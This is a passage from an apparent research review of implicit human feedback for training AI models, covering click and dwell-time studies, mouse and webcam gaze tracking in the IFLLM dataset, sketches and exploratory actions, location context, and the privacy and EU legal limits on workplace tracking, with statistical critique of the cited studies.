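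If an agent takes 200 steps and the user throws everything away, the user has clearly rejected the result, but the log doesn't show which step went wrong. Delay also conflicts with Cursor's five-hour cycle, because the company may have replaced the version that did a six-hour task by the time the user judges it. Cursor warns that training on an older version's actions makes learning harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. It would have to slow the cycle or accept some outdated feedback.

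Users can also give feedback while the agent is still working. Users in SWE-chat interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and an interruption at least shows what the agent was doing when the user lost patience.

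## Mouse movement, keystrokes and gaze

An applicant who reads two drafts and copies one may leave no message or edit for a developer to study, but while reading they scroll, move the pointer and look at some sentences longer than others. Web search companies have long used such behaviour to judge which pages are relevant, and researchers first identified most of its pitfalls in web search.

### Clicks, reading time and the pointer in web search

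In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tested whether clicking a search result shows that the user prefers it. They tracked the eyes of Cornell students who were answering ten questions with Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. This alone proves little, because Google's first result is usually the better one. For a second group, the team secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others. They also asked judges which results looked most promising.

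In 24 searches across the normal and swapped lists, the student clicked only one of the top two results and the judges preferred the second. The student clicked the first in 15 of those searches. This is position bias, the tendency to choose something because of where it appears. Joachims and colleagues attributed it to trust in Google's ranking. They also found that students clicked worse results when the whole list was worse, so a click may only mean that the student thought the result was the best of those they saw.

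They addressed this by turning clicks into comparisons. If a student skipped results 1 and 2 and clicked result 3, the team recorded 3 as preferred to 1 and 2. They recorded nothing about result 4 because the student might not have seen it. These comparisons matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges matched each other 89.5% of the time. Agreement with the judges stayed at about 80% in the swapped and reversed lists. The records have the same form as the pairwise comparisons used to train a reward model, although nobody asked the students to compare results.

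Another rule was to prefer a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it. Joachims and colleagues calculated that this rule would be right 62.4% of the time for someone who always clicked the first result. The order of the options alone can therefore produce an accuracy in the low sixties.

Search companies also used dwell time, the time someone spends on a page after clicking. A common rule counted 30 seconds or more as satisfaction. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two cases where this rule fails. A person who searched for a medical condition spent 55 seconds on a difficult page, and judges rated the visit unsatisfactory. Another person looked up what to serve with chicken and was satisfied after 19 seconds. Kim and colleagues predicted satisfaction better by estimating how long satisfied and dissatisfied people stay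 on pages of a given topic, length and reading difficulty.

Pointer movement gives some evidence of a search result's relevance even when nobody clicks. *No Clicks, No Problem* (Huang, White and Dumais, 2011) recorded pointer positions during 366,473 Bing searches by Microsoft employees. To keep the data small, the script saved a position only when the pointer had rested for 40 milliseconds. The share of searches in which people hovered over a result had a correlation of 0.46 with trained judges' ratings of its relevance, compared with 0.42 for the share in which they clicked it. For results of searches without clicks, several hover measures combined had a correlation of 0.28 with the ratings, based on only 96 results.

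The pointer is a rough guide to where someone is looking. In one laboratory test, it was on average 178 pixels from the point of gaze. Its meaning also depends on what the person is doing. *User See, User Point* (Huang, White and Buscher, 2012), a study of 36 people, distinguishes reading, hesitating, scrolling and clicking, and argues that each has a different meaning.

Some people don't click a search result because the results page has already given them their answer. Huang, White and Dumais examined 859 searches that were phrased as questions and ended without a click, and found the answer on the results page in 184 of them. The pointer travelled an average of 1,084 pixels in those searches, compared with 1,521 in the others.

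Nearly all users of chat assistants are in this position, because the answer is already on the page. Chang and colleagues note that people seldom follow the links in chat answers, and that nobody knows how to turn the clicks that do occur into reliable training signals. Developers therefore lack the click data that search companies relied on most, and are left with data on how people read.

### What IFLLM recorded

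Chang and colleagues built the IFLLM dataset to find out whether reading behaviour reveals which answer a person prefers. Workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk used their own computers and webcams. Each worker chose a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles selected to be familiar but not well known, then asked at least three questions about it over at least 90 seconds. Four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, supplied the answers.

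In some tasks the worker saw one answer at a time, scored it from 1 to 5 and said whether it was better than the previous one. In others they saw two answers side by side and chose between them. About every 0.1 seconds, the website recorded the pointer's position and an estimate of where the worker was looking, including the character of text at that point. The estimate came from WebGazer, a program that predicts gaze from webcam images after the user calibrates it by looking at known points.

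Webcam tracking is much less precise than a laboratory eye tracker, so the team used large text and accepted workers whose calibration reached 70% accuracy. They then removed 24 of the 83 workers, mainly for weak summaries of their conversations, leaving 59. The paper reports a total of 641 single-answer and 695 pairwise tasks, but attributes it to 83 workers in one place and 59 in another. These are probably counts of questions rather than tasks, because each task required at least three questions and the team later trained on 695 pairwise questions.

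The recordings became well over 100 features, which are numbers that a program can use to make a prediction. They included:

- the length of the question and of each answer
- how far into each answer the worker got
- how long they spent on each answer, in seconds and as a share of the total
- their average position in the text during each of 20 equal slices of time
- the difference between the left and right answers on several of these measures

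The team trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, to predict the worker's choice from these features. They measured its accuracy with five-fold cross-validation, splitting the comparisons into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four.

The table gives the results for pairwise comparisons. The last column shows the average gain on a ten-point quality scale when the team used each source of preferences to train language models.

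| Source of preferences | Accuracy | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers (ModernBERT, a small language model) | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Random forest, all features | 60.7% | Not reported |
| Random forest, best 50 features | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Best 50 features, without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Best 50 features, without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| The workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

The text of the answers barely helped predict these choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to pick the better answer without training on the data, matched the workers 53% of the time. Chang and colleagues suggest that all four models gave good answers with few errors a newcomer to the topic could spot, so small differences in taste, or inconsistency, would decide many of the choices.

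### Why the mouse helps with long answers

Long answers did not fit in their boxes on the IFLLM website, so workers had to move the pointer into the box to scroll. The pointer then followed their reading, and its position correlated strongly with gaze position. Short answers needed no scrolling, so workers could leave the pointer anywhere while reading. The correlation was weak for these answers, and the random forest relied more on gaze.

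This explanation depends on the page design. With two scrolling boxes side by side, the pointer shows which answer someone is scrolling through. In an ordinary single-column chat window, a developer would learn how far the user scrolled but would have no second answer for comparison. Phones usually have no pointer.

Answer position affected reading here too. Workers read the left answer faster than the right one. They focused on the opening words of the right answer and slightly further down in the left one.

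### Testing the 64%

An accuracy of 64.2% on 695 comparisons means that the random forest predicted about 446 choices correctly, roughly 60 more than the text model. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent cases is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.642 and n = 695, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 60.6% to 67.7%. The text model's interval is 51.8% to 59.2%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone if the comparisons are independent.

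The comparisons are probably not independent. A worker asked several questions in a row about one topic, and the same two models answered all of them. In the worst case, where predictions within each three-question conversation are always right or wrong together, there are only about 232 independent cases and the margin of error grows from 3.6 points to 6.2. Also, 27 workers did 80% of the tasks. Chang and colleagues don't say whether they kept each worker's comparisons together when they split the data into five parts. If they didn't, the random forest could learn a worker's habits in training and use them in the test. However, adding the identities of the five most active workers to the model did not improve it, so personal habits may have had little effect.

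The feature selection is a clearer flaw. The team trained a random forest on all the data, kept the 50 features with the most weight, and only then ran the cross-validation, so the comparisons used for testing had already helped decide which features the model would use.

If 100 features have no real connection with people's choices, about five of them will still, in a sample of 695, have a chance correlation with those choices stronger than 0.074 in either direction. If someone selects those five using all the data, the features will seem to work on the test portion too, because that portion helped produce the chance correlations, but they would not predict the choices of new users.

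The results in the table put a rough limit on how much the leak could have inflated accuracy. Without feature selection, accuracy was 60.7%, so 5.2 of the 8.7 points gained over the text model do not depend on selection. The other 3.4 could come from the leak or from removing useless features, which often helps a random forest. Selecting features separately within each training portion would have distinguished these explanations. The 5.2-point gain is about twice its standard error if the two models' mistakes are independent, so a real effect is likely but its size is uncertain.

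Some features cover the whole recording, including the time when workers marked their choice below the answers, so the pointer's path to the buttons may also have leaked some of those choices. The team also computed versions of most time features that leave out their estimate of this period, but they used both kinds.

Even if the reported accuracy is correct, the prediction is weak evidence about any single choice. By the formula used earlier for comparisons, an accuracy of 64.2% gives about 0.06 bit, and 60.7% gives about 0.03. A developer would need between 17 and 30 such predictions to learn as much about people's choices as from one recorded choice. Collecting them could still be worthwhile, since people read far more answers than they rate.

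But the results were poorer when workers saw one answer at a time, which is how assistants usually show them. A random forest predicting workers' scores for single answers explained only about 5% of the variation. It did better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, with 62.9% accuracy. That test had only 248 comparisons, because 70% of workers' judgements favoured the current answer and the team discarded many of those to balance the data. The two answers also responded to different questions, so these are not the kind of preference pairs DPO normally uses.

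### From predicted choices to trained models

Chang and colleagues then tested whether better predictions make better language models. They first trained eight small models, of 1 to 4 billion parameters, to imitate all the answers in the dataset. Next, they used each reward model's predictions to label one answer in every pair as preferred, and trained on these labels with a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers to 300 new questions before and after the DPO step.

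The average score rose by 0.35 points with mouse features and no gaze, compared with 0.12 for the text model. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. The gain was 0.22 for short answers and 0.43 for long ones, which fits the explanation about scrolling.

However, the two main results come from different models. The random forest that reached 64.2% accuracy used both mouse and gaze, and training on its predictions gained only 0.19, which is not clearly better than the text model. Dropping gaze lowered accuracy by 1.5 points but nearly doubled the gain. Chang and colleagues suspect that the version with gaze learned noise from the webcam data. Their explanation is plausible, but accuracy is a poor guide to which signal to collect when the most accurate reward model doesn't produce the best language model.

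Training on the workers' own choices gained only 0.11, which also seems odd, because training on predictions of those choices helped more. But a choice comes with no measure of confidence, so the team had to use a different version of DPO for it. Because both the data and the training method changed, the comparison doesn't show that a developer should prefer mouse movements to asking people.

The mouse model required those choices, because the random forest was trained to interpret the movements using 695 explicit judgements. A developer could collect such judgements from a few users and apply the resulting model to many others, but Chang and colleagues did not test it on a separate group of users or a different website.

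The method also requires a person to read every answer it scores, whereas an ordinary reward model needs only the text. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that each round of RLHF would require showing the new answers to users.

In a small check of the automatic scores, two workers each judged one model's answers to 30 questions. They agreed with GPT-4.1 mini about as well as with each other, and they preferred the model's answers after training on mouse and gaze together to its answers before that training. The check did not include the mouse-only version that had the best result.

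### Eye tracking in the laboratory

A dedicated eye tracker should work better than a webcam if webcam noise is what limits gaze as a signal. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used one to record the gaze of 24 people 60 times a second as they read pairs of answers on a 27-inch monitor. It took 360 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, and paired the two most contrasting answers to each.

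Readers spent more time per word on the rejected answers. The effect size was 0.20, meaning the average difference within a pair was a fifth of the typical spread of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, readers spent longer per word on the rejected answer in about 58% of pairs. This is a small effect for clean data, though a model that combined several gaze measures might do better.

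The result seems to contradict IFLLM, where workers tended to spend more time on the answers they liked, but the measures differ. Preferred answers in the laboratory study contained more words, so a person could read them faster per word and still spend longer on them overall. The 24 readers also chose an answer from each pair, but this analysis used the preference labels from the original dataset, so it shows how people read answers that others had rejected. In pairs where all three readers assigned to the same material agreed, the effect was slightly larger, at 0.26.

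Some of the slower reading probably came from the wording of the answers and may have had nothing to do with judgement. The team ran the answers through a program that predicts eye movements from text alone, and it also predicted longer reading times per word for rejected answers, with an effect size of 0.12. This smaller effect disappeared in the pairs on which the readers agreed, while the effect in real gaze remained.

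Programs that predict gaze are attractive because real gaze data are expensive to collect. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) tests a reward model that receives predicted gaze, such as the likely number of pauses on each word, as well as the text. The paper reports accuracy gains of over 10% on established preference datasets. But the gaze was predicted from the same text, so it held no information about how the person who made the choice had read it. The predictions may have helped the reward model by marking words that people generally read slowly. They would not show that an applicant lingered on a sentence because it misstated their job.

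### Faces and brain signals

Facial expressions and brain activity may show a person's reaction more directly, but most research so far has used tasks much simpler than judging a written answer.

In *Learning via Social Awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) recorded people's faces as they looked at sketches drawn by a neural network, then trained the system to draw sketches that it predicted would lead to more positive expressions. New viewers rated the resulting sketches more highly and reacted to them more positively. Sketches suit this method because people take them in at once and often find them funny. By contrast, an applicant may show no expression while reading an excellent cover letter written by an AI assistant, or smile at an absurd mistake in a bad one.

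The best-known brain signal for this purpose is the error-related potential, a change in electrical activity after a person notices a mistake. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto et al., 2017), people wore an electrode cap while watching a robot choose between two objects. When the system detected the signal, the robot switched to the other object. There were only two options, so if one was wrong, the other was right. A person reading a letter, by contrast, may notice several faults over a minute, and the researcher would have to match each signal to a phrase.

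Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Papadopoulos and colleagues use gaze to predict which of two AI-generated images a person prefers and how confident that person is. Images suit this method better than text because a person can look back and forth between two of them in seconds.

### The same recordings as demonstrations

HCI researchers often use recordings of mouse and keyboard activity to work out what a person is doing rather than what they prefer. For *Exploring Natural Language Processing Methods for Interactive Behaviour Modelling* (Zhang, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2023), 39 people edited a text, edited images and filled in questionnaires on their own computers, producing 1.14 million mouse actions and 205,000 keyboard actions.

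The team searched these for recurring sequences with byte pair encoding, a method that language models use to break text into pieces. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair. Applied to keystrokes, it can merge the separate presses and releases of a keyboard shortcut into one unit. A classifier that used these units was better at recognising which task a person was doing than the alternatives the team tried. Measures of mouse skill also differed between people using a touchpad and those using a mouse, so slow pointer movement could reflect the hardware rather than hesitation.

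In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. According to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026), the company argued that agents meant to help people with everyday tasks on computers need "real examples of how people actually use them".

Such examples are demonstrations, such as an employee sorting a spreadsheet column and copying a total. The log doesn't show whether the employee would have preferred another method. IFLLM also recorded the pointer, but each recording came with two answers and a choice between them. To get preference data from its logs, Meta would have to add a comparison, for example by having an agent propose a step and recording when the employee does something else.

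Employees objected, and more than 1,500 signed a petition. By early June Meta had told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, though Hale (*'We have heard your concerns'*, 2026) thought it unlikely that the company would grant every request for a permanent one. On 22 June Washenko (*Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, 2026) reported that Meta had paused the programme after sensitive data from it became visible to the whole company. The next day Fadilpašić (*Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*, 2026) wrote that nobody knew how long the pause would last. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

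### From screen activity to a description of the user

A third use of recorded computer activity is to build a description of the user. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) used a model to generate short statements about a person from what was on their screen, each with a level of confidence. From messages with a friend, for example, it might infer that the user is preparing to attend a wedding. The system retrieves related statements when it receives new observations, and revises them as evidence accumulates. An assistant can then use the statements to offer help that the user hasn't asked for.

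These statements resemble the written preferences that CIPHER inferred from edits, but they draw on everything a person does at the computer. They are neither demonstrations nor comparisons. If an applicant had spent the morning reading about a warehouse's night shifts, an assistant could mention night work in the cover letter without being told to, but it could be wrong about why they were reading. A confidence level helps only if it is accurate, and a statement about someone's interests isn't enough to determine which of two letters they would rather send.

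A wider recording includes more about other people. In the wedding example, the friend's messages also become evidence, and the friend may not know the software exists.

### Consent and the law

Unlike people who rate an answer, people whose pointer a website tracks may not know they are being recorded, and can't easily tell what the recording reveals. Chang and colleagues asked for consent, had approval from their university's ethics board, saved no video and replaced workers' identifiers before releasing the data. They warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements without permission.

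Consent is more doubtful at work. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent counts only if a person gives it freely, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer. A company can sometimes rely on another legal ground, but it must still tell people why it is collecting their data and collect no more than that purpose requires. Meta said it would use its recordings only for training, but the exposure in June shows that such a promise gives little protection if the company doesn't also control who can open the files.

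The EU's AI Act also regulates emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. This means data, such as facial images, produced by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. Since February 2025 the Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires those who use it to tell the people affected.

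These rules matter for preference data because the Act lists satisfaction among its examples of emotions. An employer that used webcams to estimate whether staff were satisfied with an AI assistant would therefore probably break the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers using the same images to predict which of two drafts an employee will choose, because a choice is not obviously an emotion.

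Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies to software that infers emotions from the rhythm of a person's keystrokes, but not to software that infers them from the words of a message, because the words are not biometric data. If an employee tells an assistant that a letter "sounds stiff", the employer may analyse the sentence for signs of annoyance, subject to the GDPR, but may not look for them in how hard or fast the employee typed it.

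## Sketches, pointing and location

A job applicant who wants a different page layout may find it easier to draw one than to describe it. Drawings, marked regions, pointing gestures and slider settings differ from the mouse and eye movements in IFLLM because people produce them deliberately to show a system what they mean. Location is a context signal, which a phone can record without any action from its owner.

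### What a sentence conveys badly

The instruction "Move the date up a bit" leaves the model to infer the new position, whereas dragging the date specifies it. An outline shows the shape of a logo more exactly than an adjective can. A circle around three lines of an address shows how far a change should extend. A slider sets a degree, such as how warm a letter should sound.

Marking a rectangle on a grid of 20 by 20 cells can record up to 15.4 bits, because there are 44,100 possible rectangles, compared with 1 bit for choosing between two pages. As with marked passages of text, this is only an upper limit on the information recorded, and some of the detail may come from an unsteady hand.

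People may not ask for small changes when they can't show where they want them. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people interactive pages that an AI system had generated, including one for drafting a cover letter, and let them point, sketch or annotate. When prompted, they suggested 332 changes. But one participant said that with an ordinary prompt box he was "afraid that it would not know where 'here' is", so he would ask only for big changes. Someone reading a log of his messages would therefore see no sign of his smaller complaints.

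A slider can also provide comparisons between outputs. If the applicant tries a warmth of 4, then 8, and settles on 6, a developer could record the letter at 6 as preferred to the other two. This implicit feedback would be wrong if the applicant had dragged the slider past 8 without reading the result.

### The systems behind the review's examples

The review by Shen and colleagues gives sketches, gestures and location as examples of the signals HCI researchers use, but it cites little work on them. For sketches and gestures, it cites TaleBrush, a 2022 system for sketching stories with a language model. A user could, for instance, draw a line that rises and then falls to set how hopeful the story should be at each point. Such a drawing is an instruction for the text rather than a judgement of it. The other four papers the review cites for multimodal feedback are about testing AI features,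 debugging language models, reflecting on personal data and chaining prompts. The sentence that mentions location cites no study.

A sketch shows exactly where a box goes, but a system needs a word or a convention to identify the box as a photo, a button or a table. *CommSketch* (2026) records what designers draw and what they say while drawing, and an AI system interprets both to help them develop ideas. Twelve people used it, and another twelve used a version that received only the sketch. With sketches alone, the AI sometimes misunderstood the basic idea of the design. Three people in that group responded to its interpretations mostly by reframing the task, and nobody in the speech group did. If three of the 24 people would have done this in either group, chance alone would put all three in the same group about one time in five, so the counts are weak evidence, though they fit the participants'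 accounts.

### One layout sketch, three uses

Suppose the applicant sketches a one-page CV with a column for contact details down the left side. The column takes up 30% of the page's width and its full height.

The applicant can give the sketch as an instruction for this page to a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text. The model has to infer which features matter, which probably include the column's position on the left but not the wobble in its edge. If the system saves the image, the log contains everything the applicant drew but not what they thought of the finished page.

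A developer could also use the sketch to choose between two finished pages. One measure of fit is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the column takes up 35% of the width on page A and 50% on page B, page A scores 30/35, or 0.86, and page B scores 30/50, or 0.60, so the developer would choose page A. The score doesn't reflect anything the applicant didn't draw, such as the typeface and the wording, so a page with unreadable text could score highest. Page A also loses points for a small difference in width that the applicant may not have cared about.

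To turn the result into a training label, the developer records page A as preferred to page B. DPO can use this pair, but the pair omits the sketch, the two scores and the reason for the choice. It also records a preference the applicant never expressed. They might have liked the wider column once they saw their long email address in it.

The model can learn to follow sketches if the request stored with the pair includes the sketch. With only "Lay out my CV" as the request, training will teach the model that narrow left columns are better in general. The developer could also skip the comparison and store the sketch with the page the applicant finally used, as a demonstration.

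### Marked regions in image training

Researchers have already trained models on marked regions of images. A 2024 dataset called Rich Human Feedback includes heatmaps of the parts of generated images that didn't match the prompt, and labels for the prompt words that were depicted incorrectly. If someone asks for a red cup on a white table and gets a white cup, a vote against the image applies to the whole image, whereas a heatmap would mark the cup and a label would mark the word "red". *RPO* (2025) explains that using this feedback for more accurate rewards requires training a model to detect such regions and words in new images.

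*ImageDoctor* (2025) uses human heatmaps to train a model that evaluates images. The model gives an image scores, draws boxes around its flaws and produces its own heatmap. Its reward during training has three parts:

- how closely its scores match people's scores
- how similar its heatmap is to the one people marked
- how well its boxes cover the flaws without including too much else

For the last part, the method averages the heatmap's intensity inside each box, so a tight box around a malformed hand scores higher than a box around the whole person. *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) uses regions in training the image generator itself.

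Pairwise votes remain the main alternative and are far more numerous. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of votes on images from more than 100 generators. The model captures overall quality, composition and attractiveness, but it doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt. The team therefore added one score that rewards including what the user asked for and another that penalises unwanted additions.

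### What people try out on a robot

People also reveal something about their tastes by what they choose to look at more closely. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small robot that helped them find items around a room. Each person chose a video, a sound and a head movement for each of four messages, one of which was that the robot was searching.

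Participants could use either of two interfaces. In one, they answered queries by picking their favourite of three options. In the other, they could browse up to 100 options and try any of them on the robot (an "exploratory action"). On average, each person answered 15 queries and made 73 exploratory actions. A query took about 27 seconds and an exploratory action about 9.

Exploratory actions are faster than answering queries, but each one gives less information about preference. In a query, the person compares three options and picks the best. Trying a sound shows only that the person thought it worth hearing, and some people tried unrelated options to learn what the robot could do.

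Dennler and colleagues therefore didn't record the options people tried as preferred. They used the actions to learn features that describe each behaviour to a reward model. From each list, their program took two options that the person had treated alike, either by trying both or by ignoring both, and one that the person had treated differently. It then calculated:

loss = max(d(alike) − d(different) + α, 0)

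Here d is the squared distance between two options' features, and α is a margin. If α is 1, d is 4 between the two similar options, and d is 3 between one of them and the third, the loss is 2, and training moves the similar pair closer together and the third option further away. If those values of d are 1 and 3, the loss is 0 and nothing changes. Options that people tend to try together end up with similar features.

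To test these features, the researchers asked 42 other people to rank robot behaviours. They trained a small reward model for each person on 70% of that person's data and used it to predict the rest. They compared the new features with four alternatives that needed no feedback from users: features from a random network, from large pretrained models, and from two types of autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress a behaviour and reconstruct it. Combining exploratory actions with an autoencoder gave the most accurate predictions for videos and sounds. For head movements, this combination did no better than the random network.

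A second test measured how quickly a simpler reward model learned a person's taste over 100 comparisons. Methods that used exploratory actions did best in 13 of 15 settings, but 12 of those wins combined the actions with an autoencoder and only one used the actions alone. The actions seem to work best when added to what a model can learn from the behaviours themselves.

None of these tests compares exploratory actions with another kind of human feedback. The researchers used the query answers to choose training settings, not to learn a second set of features for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether an hour of exploring is more useful than an hour of answering queries.

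The method also assumes that ignoring an option is a sign of preference. People decided what to try from brief summaries, such as a graph of a sound's frequencies, so they may have passed over sounds they would have liked. Dennler and colleagues add that people who already know a robot well may explore less, which would produce less data to learn from.

### Interfaces that invite a response

Kim and colleagues provide more evidence that ignoring something isn't the same as rejecting it. They built DITTO, a system that generates an interactive page and adds elements that invite the user to change it, such as question marks, alternative designs and rough layout sketches. The researchers call such pages elicitive interfaces because they are meant to draw out preferences that users haven't expressed or formed.

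Twelve people each used DITTO for a learning task, a writing task and a planning task. They responded to 139 (42%) of the 330 prompts it showed them. They rated the prompts they ignored about as welcome as those they used (3.97 and 3.98 on a five-point scale). Some said that seeing an alternative had confirmed that they liked the page as it was. A developer who logged every ignored prompt as unwanted would misread these people and miss some users' approval of the page.

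Participants said that 63% of the preferences they rated had come from seeing the prompt rather than already being on their mind. When they responded, they chose one of the alternatives offered 79% of the time, so the log depends heavily on what the system suggested. The look of the page mattered too. Participants said that a polished page felt finished, and they responded to 47% of the rough sketches.

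Kim and colleagues conclude that responses varied more with the person than with the task. The table shows how much of the variation across the 36 sessions person and task could each account for. The last row gives the average expected if neither made any difference.

| Measure | Explained by person | Explained by task |
|---|---|---|
| How welcome the prompts were | 43% | 4% |
| How often people responded | 48% | 3% |
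| Satisfaction with the page | 47% | 5% |
| Whether people typed or clicked | 35% | 15% |
| Expected by chance | 31% | 6% |

By chance alone, the person would be expected to explain 11/35 of the variation and the task 2/35, because there were 12 people but only three tasks, and dividing random numbers into more groups tends to explain more of their variation. The person's share is well above chance for the first three measures. For typing or clicking, it is close to chance, while the task's share is more than twice the chance level. The form of input people prefer may therefore depend on the task at least as much as on the person. None of the differences was statistically significant, so a larger study could change any of these findings.

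Three of the participants later used DITTO for six or seven sessions over several days. All three preferred a few general sliders, such as one for how forcefully the system should ask, over choosing individual kinds of prompt. A profile based on each person's first three sessions predicted how they would feel about later prompts better than it predicted whether they would respond. Three people are too few to show how common such stable habits are. The studies also had no version of DITTO without prompts, so they can't show how much the prompts improved the pages.

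### The same request in two places

Suppose a lunch app asks 200 people to choose between a quick sandwich bar and a slow restaurant. All 100 people at work choose the sandwich bar, and all 100 at home choose the restaurant. Without location data, a reward model best fits this even split by giving the two places equal scores. It then predicts each choice no better than a coin toss, even though location would predict every one correctly.

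The solution is to make the reward depend on the context c as well as the request x and the output y. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A, c) − r(x, B, c))))

If 90 of the 100 people at work choose the sandwich bar and 90 of the 100 at home choose the restaurant, the best-fitting difference in the sandwich bar's favour is log(90/10), or about 2.2, at work and about −2.2 at home. When everyone at a location makes the same choice, there is no finite best fit, and training keeps widening the difference until something stops it.

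Location helps only if it affects the two scores differently. Adding one point to both places' scores for everyone at home leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the reward model has to learn a combination, such as "slow and at home".

The problem is harder to see when the split is uneven. If 150 people answered from work and 50 from home, a model without location would score the sandwich bar higher by log(3), or about 1.1. It would predict about three quarters of the choices correctly but recommend the wrong lunch to everyone at home.

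Adding location creates two new problems. First, the people at home may be different from the people at work, perhaps retired or caring for children, and the model could mistake their tastes for an effect of place. It would then give bad advice to an office worker who is at home for the day. Observing the same people in both places would help separate these explanations. Second, the data become sparse. Two places, four times of day and eight activities make 64 combinations, which leaves about three of the 200 choices for each.

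### Assistants that choose their moment

Context matters especially for proactive assistants, which offer help before anyone asks. A reminder that is useful on the way to a shop can be irritating in a meeting. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people's openness to phone notifications depends on what they are doing, the message's content and sender, and how they have responded before. It also describes earlier assistants that used wearable sensors to decide when to help, and one whose developers trained a reward model on people's decisions to accept or reject help.

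Their own assistant considers the user's current activity, recent interactions, and signals such as time or location. It decides whether to stay silent and, if not, what to say. Because long recordings of people's daily lives are expensive and intrusive, Xuan and colleagues trained it on simulated people:

1. They took 1,000 profiles from a collection based on US census statistics.
2. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each profile.
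3. At suitable moments, a simulated assistant proposed an action. The simulated user said whether it was welcome, why, and what response they would have preferred.
4. The team used about 100,000 of these records to train a small Llama model to recognise which kinds of preference applied and to write a suitable response.

One such preference might be to hear about deliveries only after 6 p.m. on weekdays. After this training, the assistant adapts to its real user on the device by adjusting the model's internal activity without changing its weights. In simulations, this worked about as well as RLHF. In a 34-person study, participants chose the personalised assistant's responses more often, and their satisfaction, trust and comfort rose as it adapted. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't isolate how much place or time contributed.

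The simulated weeks also differ from real ones. Work made up 24% of activities, compared with 6.5% in survey data matched to the same profiles, and travel made up 8%, compared with 17.4%. The assistant was therefore trained on relatively few journeys, where location may matter a good deal. Human raters considered 67% of a sample of the examples usable, 25% borderline and 8% unusable. But even a plausible example contains a language model's prediction of how someone would react in a given place, so the training data can't reveal an effect of location that the model doesn't already predict.

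### Why little of this reaches training

The most obvious obstacle is scale. The 25 people who designed signals for Kuri produced about 1,800 exploratory actions in total. The voting site collected the image reward model's 5 million pairs of votes over almost 14 months, or about 12,000 a day. At that rate, it gathered 1,800 usable records in under four hours.

HCI researchers also tend to build an interface for a single study, and its records can't be interpreted without that interface. DITTO generated a different page for every task, so Kim and colleagues found only six pairs of choices in which the same person had faced a comparable decision twice. That is enough to study how people respond to prompts, but far too little to teach a model which layouts people like.

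The studies in this section also lack a common data format. They recorded drawings with speech, lists of tried and ignored options, responses to prompts, and heatmaps. A developer would have to convert each of these differently, whereas almost any preference-training program accepts a request, two outputs and a choice between them. Shen and colleagues note that HCI researchers seldom study ratings and rankings, so their logs may not contain the comparisons that this format requires.

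Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planning from the start to train models on the feedback. For *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), the team had a language model write code for a large set of app screens, then built interfaces for collecting designers' feedback on them. They first used an automatic quality score to remove the obviously bad screens, so that designers could spend their time on subtler faults. They then used the feedback to fine-tune models that write interface code.

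Multimodal models could make the conversion easier, because a developer can give them a drawing or heatmap directly instead of writing a program to interpret it. *RPO* tested a version of this idea by having GPT-4o turn the heatmaps and word labels from Rich Human Feedback into written editing instructions, which an image model then carried out. A developer could use the images before and after an edit as a preference pair if the edit improved the image.

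The same experiment suggests that a model might replace the human marks. The researchers compared the heatmaps with written critiques from LLaVA-Critic, a model that evaluates images, and chose the critiques for their method. They used reward models rather than people to score the edited images. GPT-4o may also follow a written critique more easily than a heatmap, in which case the result reflects GPT-4o's ability to interpret heatmaps more than the information in people's marks. Turning a heatmap into a sentence also brings back the problem that marking a region was supposed to solve.

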